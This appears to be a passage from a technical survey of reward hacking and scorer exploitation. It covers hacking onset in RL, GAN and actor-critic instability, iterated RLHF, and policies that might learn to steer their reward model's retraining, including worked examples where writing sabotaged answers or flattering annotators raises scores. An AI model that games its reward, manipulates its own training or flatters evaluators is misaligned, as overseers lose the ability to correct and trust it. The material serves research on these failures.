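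Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the programs hack. Some policies with higher hacking rates before training reached onset later. From the same starting policy, onset shifted substantially with the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, and it also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. None of this variation within an environment can come from the checker, which is the same hand-written program every time.

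Hacking tended to start earlier when there were more attempts per problem. This is unsurprising, because a larger group is more likely to contain a hack. If one attempt in 200 is a hack, a group of 16 contains at least one 7.7% of the time, and a group of 64 does 27% of the time. GRPO also gives a lone success a larger advantage in a larger group. If one attempt earns 3.5 and all the others earn 0.5, its advantage is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

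Training on easy problems first also made hacking begin sooner. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering groups the hard problems at the end, where few correct programs compete with the hacks.

They built a simulator to predict onset before a run begins. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or neither. It learns from past runs how each outcome shifts those probabilities, on that problem and on others. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for eight new recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each recipe. Four problem orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones, and slightly improved the rate of honest solutions. The results cover two known loopholes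 and one family of models, so they do not show that the simulator could predict a hack nobody has thought of.

### Whether "adversarial" means more than search

Exploitation does not require a second adaptive part. It occurs when one learner trains against a frozen reward model or a hand-written checker, and it occurs in best-of-n, where there is no learner. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to three forces: compressing complex human aims into a simple score, optimizing that score strongly, and the policy and evaluator adapting to each other. The experiments with frozen scorers indicate that the first two are enough. They do not show what mutual adaptation adds, since retraining a reward model could remove its errors or just move them elsewhere.

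Gao and colleagues reserve the word "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it. Wang and colleagues describe a similar escalation, in which a policy first pads its answers to raise its score, then exploits a judge's known biases, and then rewrites the tests. In their account, the policy eventually treats the evaluator as a separate problem from the task.

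One way to define "exploitation" so that it can be tested is to ask how the policy gets information about the scorer's errors. A search finds an error by trying it by chance and receiving a high score. A policy with a model of the scorer could target an error it has never been rewarded for.

Most of the evidence with frozen scorers fits plain search. Deng and colleagues' simulator predicts onset well, even though it represents only outcomes becoming more or less frequent, and not what a policy believes about its checker. Similarly, a policy could arrive at Qwen's empty sentence by producing shorter, safer answers and being rewarded for them.

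The experiment on o3 by Højmark and colleagues is harder to explain this way, since documents about the grader were enough to change the model's behaviour. A policy that responds to such documents might exploit a flaw the first time a document describes it, and a forecast based on how often the policy had hacked before would miss this. The grader could still be frozen. Researchers have trained adversaries to beat a Go program whose weights never changed. Whether one part is adversarial in this sense depends on the information it has about the other part, which need not adapt.

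## Instability when both parts learn

A frozen scorer keeps its errors for as long as a policy trains against it. The obvious remedy is to keep training the scorer on the policy's current outputs, so that each error is corrected soon after the policy finds it. GANs and most actor-critic methods already work this way, and both have a reputation for being difficult to train. Joint training might therefore stop the policy from exploiting the scorer's errors, or it might only replace that problem with instability, where the two parts cycle, diverge or collapse.

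### A game that never settles

The smallest example has two numbers. One player chooses $x$ and wants the product $xy$ to be as low as possible. The other chooses $y$ and wants it as high as possible. The only Nash equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both take gradient steps at the same moment, with learning rate $\eta$, then

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta x,$$

and the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

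$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps, the players are $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$ times as far from the equilibrium as at the start and have circled it about one and a half times. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. With $\eta=0.01$, 1,000 steps take the players through about the same angle and leave them 5% further from the equilibrium than at the start. With infinitely small steps, they would circle at a constant distance.

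A single loss rules this out. When weights $w$ follow the gradient of a loss $L$ downhill in infinitely small steps,

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\|\nabla L(w)\|^2\le 0,$$

so the loss falls whenever the weights move, and they can never return to a point they have left. The $xy$ game has no such quantity. A loss whose downhill direction matched both players' updates would need $\partial L/\partial x=y$ and $\partial L/\partial y=-x$. Its mixed second derivative would then be 1 if we differentiated by $x$ first and −1 if we differentiated by $y$ first, but for a smooth function the order makes no difference. Gradient descent on a single loss can still diverge if its steps are too large, but near an ordinary minimum a small enough step always cures that. In the $xy$ game no step size does.

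In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) show that this game arises in a very simple GAN. Their real data consist of the single value 0, the generator always outputs one number, and the discriminator scores an output by multiplying it by one weight. With the simplest choice of loss, the two play the $xy$ game. The discriminator's slope pushes the generator's output towards 0 and keeps steepening until the output gets there, so it pushes the output past 0. The discriminator's objective doesn't favour a flat slope, even when the generator matches the data exactly.

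Giving the players different learning rates does not make them converge. With rate $a$ for $x$ and rate $b$ for $y$, the quantity $bx^2+ay^2$ grows by a factor $1+ab$ at every step, so the players spiral outwards along an ellipse instead of a circle. Mescheder and colleagues also found that using two rates did not help on their miniature GAN. If the players move in turn, they stop spiralling outwards but stay on a closed orbit. A *gradient penalty*, which penalizes the discriminator for the steepness of its scores, moves the players towards the equilibrium. In the $xy$ game it subtracts $\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$ from the second player's objective, whose update becomes $y\leftarrow y+\eta(x-cy)$. The table starts from $x=1$, $y=0$ with $\eta=0.1$.

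| Updates | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous, no penalty | 1.64 |
| In turn, no penalty | About 1 |
| Simultaneous, penalty $c=1$ | 0.008 |
| Simultaneous, penalty $c=2$ | 0.0004 |
| Simultaneous, penalty $c=10$ | 0.37 |

At $c=2$ the players stop circling. A much stronger penalty keeps $y$ so close to zero that $x$ gets little guidance and converges slowly.

Training the discriminator to completion before every generator step also works in principle. Suppose $y$ must stay between −1 and 1. The best $y$ is then 1 when $x$ is positive and −1 when $x$ is negative, so the player choosing $x$ is effectively minimizing $|x|$, which is a single loss. Wasserstein GANs, a popular variant, limit the discriminator in roughly this way. According to Mescheder and colleagues, these GANs converge if the discriminator always trains to completion, but generally don't if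 it takes a fixed number of steps per generator step, which is how engineers usually train them. Similarly, an actor with a perfectly accurate critic counted as one agent because the critic had finished responding before anyone judged the pair's behaviour.

### Image generators

Early convergence proofs for GANs assumed that the real data spread over the whole space of possible outputs. Photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of pixel arrays, and a discriminator's output can change steeply in the directions that lead out of that part. Mescheder and colleagues prove that a gradient penalty, on either real or generated images, makes GAN training converge even for such data. The proof requires a small learning rate, a generator that can reproduce the real distribution exactly, and a starting point close enough to the equilibrium. In practice, a penalty on real images let them train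 stably on all thousand ImageNet categories and on celebrity faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Without it, training soon ended in *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image however varied the real ones are.

The condition about starting close enough excludes many cases. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small GANs on StackedMNIST, an image dataset with 1,000 equally common types, and counted the types that each generator could make. They compared the original GAN loss with a paired loss, which judges how real a generated image looks relative to a real one.

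| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Diverged | 693 of 1,000 types |
| Paired | Diverged | All 1,000 types |

Both losses are proven to converge locally when the penalty covers only real images, but training diverged with both. Varying the penalty's strength by a factor of a thousand made no difference for the paired loss. Early in training, the generated images look nothing like the real ones, so a penalty at the real images barely limits the discriminator's gradients at the generated ones, and those gradients exploded.

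The original loss with both penalties trained stably but still missed 307 types. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which trains the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary can separate them, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its samples just across that boundary. The paired loss removes this shortcut by comparing each sample with a real image. Mode collapse is therefore a separate failure from divergence, and a method can fix one without fixing the other.

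The image generator R3GAN uses the paired loss and both penalties. On faces at 256 by 256 pixels, it scored 2.75 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, against 3.78 for the established StyleGAN2. Much of the old fragility is gone, since R3GAN works without most of the tricks that earlier GANs needed, but some remains. The proof still applies only near the equilibrium, and the design uses a small learning rate and avoids momentum and normalization layers, because changing these choices often made StyleGAN training fail.

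### Good images without an equilibrium

Theorists had studied rotation mostly in toy games. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for it in GANs trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found it in every GAN they tested. They measured the angle between the two networks' combined update and the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. They also computed eigenvalues that describe how the updates change around the final weights. These eigenvalues are always real near a minimum of a single loss, and an imaginary part indicates rotation.

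The final weights were mostly stable and produced good images, even though they were not Nash equilibria. In each case, some change to the generator's weights alone would have lowered its loss.

Berard and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example in which the generator has two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the discriminator has one, $\varphi$. The system rests at $\theta_1=\theta_2=1$ and $\varphi=0$. If the discriminator stays there, the generator's loss is

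$$(\theta_2-1)^2-\tfrac12(\theta_1-1)^2,$$

so moving $\theta_1$ away from 1 in either direction lowers it. Suppose $\theta_1$ drifts to 1.1. Against a frozen discriminator it would keep going. A learning discriminator lowers $\varphi$ in response, and once $\varphi$ reaches about −0.1 the generator's gradient reverses and pushes $\theta_1$ back. The same thing can hold a ball in place on a rotating saddle, because the downhill direction keeps turning before the ball can roll off.

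In a GAN of this kind, only the discriminator's continued learning keeps the generator from exploiting it. If an engineer froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the exploitation would begin. The finding also affects the causal test for agents, because the theorem of Kenton and colleagues assumes that every agent plays a best response, and these generators were not playing one even after training had settled. The test might still show that each network responds to its own loss, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that it counted the agents correctly.

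### Actors that find their critics' errors

In the actor-critic version of a GAN that Pfau and Vinyals describe, the actor cannot affect the reward, so any improvement the critic predicts is an error. They also had to keep the actor blind to make the correspondence exact, since an actor that could see the real image would just output it.

The correspondence breaks down over remedies. Freezing whichever network has got too far ahead helps in both fields. Most actor-critic systems keep a *replay buffer*, a store of the actor's past actions on which the critic goes on training. When Pfau and Vinyals tried the same with GANs, they could not get correct samples even for simple distributions. Other remedies exist only for critics, because a critic has a source of error that a discriminator lacks. A discriminator learns from labels that are known to be right, since the engineers know which images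 are real. A critic in a task with many steps usually learns from the target

$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big),$$

which is the reward $r$ just received plus the critic's own estimate, discounted by $\gamma$, of what the actor will earn from the next state $s'$.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows how training an actor against a learned critic can lead to overestimated values. An actor trained to maximize the critic's estimates tends to find actions that the critic overrates, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. The critic's training target then carries the overestimate back into the value estimates for earlier states. If every update errs by 0.1 in the same direction and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the errors add up to 10.

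Fujimoto and colleagues also show that the actor's learning is a necessary part of the failure. Engineers often compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the critic, called a target network. They removed the target network in tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates became more volatile but still converged. When the policy learned from the estimates, they diverged.

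Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It also updates the actor half as often as the critics, and adds noise to the actions in the target so that the actor cannot exploit narrow peaks in the estimates. The table gives average returns over ten runs on four simulated robots. The baseline is an older algorithm with one critic, tuned the same way as TD3.

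| Robot | Baseline | Baseline with the lower of two estimates | Full TD3 | TD3 without the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 564 | 3,819 | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 2,362 | 3,979 | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 1,062 | 1,134 | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,401 | 6,470 | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Taking the lower estimate by itself raised the return almost sevenfold on Ant but cut it by 23% on HalfCheetah, where the full algorithm did slightly better without that step. Overestimation was evidently the main obstacle on some tasks and a minor one on others.

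The lower estimate is also biased. If two critics have independent errors from a standard normal distribution, the lower of their estimates is too low by 0.56 on average. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this the safer error, because the actor avoids actions whose values the critic underestimates, so the error spreads less. Later work, such as *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), tries to correct the underestimation as well. Researchers still build on TD3, as in the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

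In these experiments, the actor exploited the critic even though the critic was learning from real rewards throughout. Continued training does not protect a scorer well when its training targets include its own errors.

### Retraining a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the founding experiments of modern RLHF, in which a policy and a reward predictor learned at the same time. People compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and the predictor learned from their choices. With 700 comparisons, policies for simulated robots nearly matched policies trained on the true reward.

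To test whether the later comparisons mattered, the researchers also used simulated annotators to train predictors only on comparisons from the beginning of training. These predictors did badly. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the predictor captured only part of the true reward, because the policy moved on to situations that the early clips did not contain. Retraining the predictor gave about the same average performance on the robots as using the true reward, but made training somewhat less stable and more variable from run to run.

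A toy model suggests why a retrained reward model need not circle for ever as the players of the $xy$ game do. Let the policy be one number $x$, with true reward $-x^2/2$, so that 0 is best. The reward model has only a slope $s$, its estimate of how the reward changes as $x$ increases, and the policy follows it. The true slope at $x$ is $-x$. After each step, fresh comparisons of the policy's current behaviour move $s$ towards the true slope at a speed $k$:

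$$x\leftarrow x+\eta s,\qquad s\leftarrow s+\eta k(-x-s).$$

The table starts from $x=1$ with a correct slope of $s=-1$, and takes 100 steps with $\eta=0.1$.

| Speed of retraining | Furthest the policy overshoots | True reward at that point (start: −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ (frozen) | 9.0, and still moving | −40.5 |
| $k=0.1$ | 2.5 | −3.0 |
| $k=1$ | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| $k=4$ | No overshoot | No loss |

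With a frozen slope, the policy reaches the best point after ten steps and keeps going, so the true reward rises and then collapses, much as it did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Slow retraining turns the collapse into large swings that gradually die down, and fast retraining removes the swings. The term $-ks$ in the reward model's update acts like the gradient penalty in the $xy$ game. It arises because the comparisons measure the true slope at the policy's current position, so the slope flattens as the policy nears the best point. The toy model has perfect annotators and only one direction in which to go wrong, so it shows at most that joint learning can settle when outside information keeps correcting the scorer.

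Comparisons of the policy's own answers are needed even before reinforcement learning starts. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and tried RLHF with every pairing. Beyond a certain point, a better policy or a better reward model did not improve the result. The best reward model did well on a standard test of human preferences. But when people and the reward model each compared answers from two of the policies to 1,000 prompts, they disagreed in 35% of cases according to the abstract, or about 40% according to the body of the paper, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

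Neither policy had yet trained against the reward model, so exploitation cannot explain the disagreement. Some of it is probably ordinary, since people also disagree with one another about two reasonable answers. Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which people and the reward model disagreed, and this improved the final policy. They then automated the filtering with a measure that weights each of the reward model's errors by how likely the policy is to write the answer in question. Training on the filtered prompts improved performance by 4.5%. An error on an answer that the policy never writes does no harm, but optimization can change which answers the policy writes.

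In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ask whether repeated retraining resolves overoptimization, postpones it or leads to a cycle of new exploits. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model chose between pairs of answers. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those choices, then used PPO to train a policy against it. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round and the gold model's scores for the policy rose, with most of the gain in the first three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every training recipe they used.

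Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. This is likely because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores. If the first policy learned to pad its answers, both answers in every new pair would be padded, so the next reward model could learn little about padding from the new comparisons but could still learn about it from the old ones. Starting each round from the original policy was also robust, while policies carried over from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

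Both of the safer choices weaken the feedback between the two parts. Accumulating comparisons keeps the reward model from fitting only the latest policy, and restarting the policy discards its adaptations to the previous reward model. The result resembles a series of separate training runs more than a GAN, with each run using a fixed reward model trained on more comparisons than the last. This may be why overoptimization shrank instead of recurring, though four rounds are too few to rule out a slower cycle.

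### Where the new labels come from

Fresh human comparisons are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to keep a reward model up to date. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule-based checker for mathematics. On a benchmark, the checker accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct answers, mostly because it could not read unusual formats. The researchers therefore trust it only when it accepts an answer. At each step, they take one of the policy's solutions that the checker accepted, have another language model alter it to reach a wrong answer, and train the reward model to score the original higher.

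Hong and colleagues report less reward hacking than with a fixed reward model and a 0.54% gain in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The gain is small, and the method has a gap where protection matters most. The wrong answers in its training pairs are altered copies of correct solutions and never the policy's own exploits. When the policy gets a problem wrong on every attempt, there is no correct solution to copy, and the reward model learns nothing from that problem. A policy that had already collapsed to one empty sentence, as in the experiment of Tiwari and colleagues, would supply no corrections at all. (Adding a discriminator to the setup is another way to keep the scorer current.)

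In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrain the reward model without new labels. Their reward model, R2M, takes as input the text of an answer and the policy's *hidden states*, the internal activations from which the policy computes each next word. After every policy update, they train R2M on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, as if annotators had preferred the first to the second. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores. Retraining changes only the final scoring layer and the module that processes the hidden states, so it takes little compute.

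R2M raised the win rate of an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2 to 38.2%, from 30.2% with a frozen reward model. This benchmark uses a language model as judge. The answers also became 8% shorter, so the higher win rate did not come from longer answers. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

Huang, Xia and colleagues found that two answers with the same preference label tend to have more similar hidden states than two with different labels. The policy's activations therefore seem to carry information about what people prefer, which could explain how accuracy improved without new labels. The team's controls support this. When they kept the self-made pairs but left out the hidden states, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only to 31.8%. On a summarization task, this version scored 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for a frozen reward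 model and 81.6% for R2M. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 26.4%.

| Study | What the scorer learns from during training | What retraining improved | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimoto and colleagues | Real rewards plus its own estimates | Little without further safeguards | Overestimates that could diverge |
| Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons of the policy's recent behaviour | Odd behaviour such as endless Pong rallies | More variation between runs than with the true reward |
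| Wolf and colleagues | Gold-model comparisons from every round | Overoptimization, mostly within three rounds | Some overoptimization after four |
| Hong and colleagues | Solutions that a checker accepts, and altered copies | Reward hacking, with a small gain in accuracy | No correction where the policy never succeeds |
| Huang, Xia and colleagues | Its own rankings and the policy's hidden states | Win rates and accuracy on held-out comparisons | No outside check on the rankings |

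Retraining reduced exploitation most reliably where the new labels came from outside the pair. R2M is the exception. It gets good results without outside labels, but its rankings have the same weakness as a critic's targets. If the policy finds an answer that R2M overrates, that answer will probably score highest in its group, and the update will then raise its score further. The held-out comparisons might not reveal this, because other models wrote the answers in them. R2M also reads the policy's hidden states, which gives the policy's weights a more direct influence on the policy's own scores. This influence matters more if a policy can learn to steer its reward model's training.

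## Whether a policy learns to steer its reward model's training

When developers retrain a reward model on a policy's answers, those answers affect the policy's later scores. Ordinary training gives the policy no reason to use this influence, because each model's update treats the other model as fixed, even when the two updates work against each other. If a policy did learn to choose answers for their effect on the reward model's next round of training, it would make much more sense to call the setup a game between agents.

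Kenton and colleagues give an example of such influence that their assumptions exclude. In it, one agent's choice affects only a second agent's payoff, and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's payoff. Suppose Ann and Ben each pick 0 or 1 without seeing the other's pick. Ben earns a point for matching Ann, and Ann earns a point whenever Ben picks 1. Within a single round, Ann's pick doesn't affect her own score. But if she picks 1 round after round, Ben will learn to pick 1, and Ann will then earn a point every round.

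A best response takes Ben's decision rule as given, so Ann's options are tied. The assumption about ties then has Ann pick the same option whatever the payoffs are, so Algorithm 2 misses her and counts only Ben. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to benefit through another agent's decision rule. An RLHF policy also affects its score directly, so the algorithm would still count it as an agent but would miss any incentive to shape the reward model.

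### The term that ordinary training leaves out

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what a policy would do if it took this influence into account. They treat repeated RLHF as a leader-follower game in which the policy leads. The policy has weights $\theta$. The reward model then trains to completion on the policy's answers and reaches the weights $\phi^*(\theta)$ that minimize its loss $L(\theta,\phi)$. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's usual objective, its average score less the KL penalty, the leader maximizes $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$. Since $\theta$ appears twice, the chain rule gives two terms:

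$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{standard policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{parameter-steering term}}.$$

PPO estimates the standard policy gradient and drops the steering term, which measures how much the score changes because the reward model changes. To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, note that the reward model's loss is flat at its minimum, so $\partial L/\partial\phi=0$ there for every $\theta$. Differentiating this condition with respect to $\theta$ gives

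$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}.$$

Gauthier and colleagues then rewrite this with *influence functions*, a tool from statistics that measures how far a fitted model would shift if one data point counted slightly more. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, with loss $\ell$, the influence is

$$I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*),$$

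where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole loss. An answer has a large influence if the reward model scores it badly wrong and the rest of the data do little to hold the weights in place. Gauthier and colleagues prove that a policy following the full gradient behaves as if its reward were

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^*}(x,y)+\bar g\cdot I(x,y),$$

where $\bar g$ describes how the average score of the policy's answers changes with the reward model's weights. They call this the *implicit effective reward*. The added term is positive for any answer that would raise the policy's average score if the reward model trained on it a little more.

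Suppose a policy controls only the length $\theta$ of its answers, and an answer's true value is $\theta(4-\theta)$, which is highest at length 2. The reward model has one weight, $w$, and gives an answer of length $y$ the score $wy$. Retraining it on the true values of answers of length $\theta$ gives $w^*=4-\theta$, which makes the score equal the true value for the answers the policy is currently writing.

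| Length $\theta$ | Score and true value | Standard gradient, $4-\theta$ | Steering term, $-\theta$ | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A policy that follows the standard gradient lengthens its answers until they reach length 4 and are worth nothing. After each retraining, the reward model scores answers of the current length correctly but scores slightly longer ones too high. A policy that follows the full gradient stops at length 2.

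The effective reward explains why. When the policy writes answers of length 3, $w$ is 1, so answers of length 2, 3 and 4 score 2, 3 and 4. Adding their influence terms of 1.33, 0 and −5.33 gives effective rewards of 3.33, 3 and −1.33. Longer answers score best now, but training on them would lower $w$ and therefore every later score.

Gauthier and colleagues call what happens to the policy that ignores steering *alignment collapse*. They say in the main text that retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits. Their appendix instead describes the policy moving on to new errors while the reward model corrects old ones, which fits the example better. Either way, collapse is not evidence that a policy has learned to steer, since it happens to a policy that ignores its influence on the reward model's training.

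### Is foresight good?

Gauthier and colleagues argue that a foresighted policy corrects itself, because it avoids answers that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates. This holds in the example above, and more generally when the reward model learns true values by minimizing squared error. If such a reward model includes an adjustable constant in all its scores, training makes its average score equal to the average label, so after retraining the policy can raise its average score only by earning better labels. The benefit depends on the labels being right, because a foresighted policy will learn to flatter or fool annotators if they are susceptible.

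The same paper also makes claims that fit poorly with self-correction. It says that answers pushing the reward model "toward overestimating their own reward receive a positive implicit bonus", and its appendix calls sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model towards overestimates. The formula favours any answer that raises later scores, whether it makes the reward model more or less accurate.

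Pairwise comparisons make the harmful case easier to construct, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not tie the average score to average quality. In a small example that is not from the paper, a reward model gives every long answer the score $w$ and every short answer $-w$. It learns $w$ from comparisons with a medium-length reference answer, which scores 0. People like the policy's long answers as much as the reference, so if the policy writes only long answers, $w$ and the average score are both 0.

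Now suppose the policy makes one answer in five short and useless, so that people always prefer the reference to it. The reward model can account for these losses only by raising $w$, which settles at 0.41. The useless answers score −0.41 and the others score 0.41, so the average rises to 0.24 even though the policy now wins 40% of its comparisons instead of 50%. A foresighted policy would have a reason to write bad short answers so that its long ones scored higher.

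The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), would not encourage this sabotage in the form they tested. FPO adds the steering term to the policy's objective with an adjustable strength. Computing the exact term is impractical for large models because it requires inverting $H$, so they use an approximation that ignores $H$ and considers only how training on an answer would change *that answer's own* score. With squared-error training, the correction becomes

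$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the true value. This is always a penalty for overrated answers and a bonus for underrated ones. When the policy in the last example is still writing only long answers, the exact term gives a useless short answer a bonus of 2, while the approximation gives it a penalty of 0.5. The approximation is the safer of the two, but it means that tests of FPO say little about how a truly foresighted policy would behave.

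### What the experiments compared

Gauthier and colleagues began with a policy that outputs 50 numbers, only three of which matter for reaching the ideal output. The true value peaks at 10, and the reward model is linear, so it cannot represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, standard training pushed the other 47 numbers away from zero and the true value fell, while FPO ended close to the ideal.

They also analyse a version in which the policy chooses its best output in every round. Retraining then only rescales the reward model's weights, so the policy stays on the line where it started and settles beyond the best point on that line. With their settings and typical starting weights, the formulas give a value of about 6 at the best point and about 4 where the policy settles. The reward model keeps learning in this version, but it gets no information about any other direction.

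The next experiment used a reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units and ran for 4,000 rounds. Standard training improved at first and then drifted away from the optimum, whereas FPO reached it. These results were consistent over five random seeds. Two simpler changes also largely eliminated the collapse, namely widening the layers to 256 units and keeping all past training data. Enlarging the store of recent data from 1 sample to 500 did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also found that accumulated comparisons work better than recent ones.

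In both experiments, FPO's correction used the true value $U$, which standard training had no access to when updating the policy. Some of FPO's advantage may therefore come from better information rather than foresight.

The language-model experiment allows a fairer comparison. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B, and a frozen copy of the same model was the oracle, which stood in for human annotators. The oracle preferred answers to which it assigned higher probability. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers to one prompt and was trained to imitate one of them. Standard training chose the answer with the highest reward-model score, while FPO added a correction to each score before choosing the highest. One version of FPO calculated the correction from the oracle's preferences. The other, called *lookahead*, estimated it from how the reward model's last update had changed its scores.

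Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison with standard training | FPO won | Standard won | Tied | FPO win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the oracle's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The lookahead result is the better test of the idea, but it is modest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 from a single training run. The estimate worked well, matching the sign of the reward model's true error about 93% of the time and changing which answer training selected in 45% of rounds.

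Some of the larger gain may come from more cautious answers. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, the policy trained with the oracle-based correction declined to answer, whereas the standard one answered 2%. The comparison also omits the untrained policy, so it does not show whether standard training made answers worse, as would happen in alignment collapse.

The theory's main limitation is its assumption that the reward model's loss is *strongly convex*, meaning shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Without this, retraining might end in any of several places, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ might jump when the policy changes slightly. Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption at 81 points during a run of the small-network experiment, and it was false at all of them. The corrections computed with and without $H$ still pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity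 of 0.956. That supports the approximation that leaves out $H$, but it doesn't show that either correction predicts how retraining would change the reward model. The assumption is more plausible in the language-model experiment, where only the reward model's final linear layer was trained.

### Hidden incentives and outer loops

Gauthier and colleagues add a steering term deliberately, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that a change to the training procedure can create a similar incentive by accident. They study learners that can do better by changing their own future data. A news recommender, for example, can improve its predictions by learning more about its users or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. An incentive is *hidden* from a learner if the behaviour would improve its performance but the learner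 would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience, and *revealed* if it would.

In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that defects gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 points per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues trained agents on the immediate reward alone, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always defected.

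The researchers then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner's objective stayed the same, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the copying was frequent. An agent that had been cooperating entered each round in a better position, so the outer loop tended to copy it.

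This happened even when the outer loop looked at only one round's reward, so planning over a longer period cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picked up a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time. To separate the two explanations, they tried an outer loop that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over a set number of rounds, and it produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop. The agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from starting conditions chosen to make this possible. A learner can therefore come to act on an incentive to shape its future data without representing the future.

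Their proposed fix, *context swapping*, rotates the learners among copies of the environment, so each one inherits the consequences of another's choices. Cooperation fell to near its original level, though it still occurred up to 20% of the time in small populations with copying after every round. None of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

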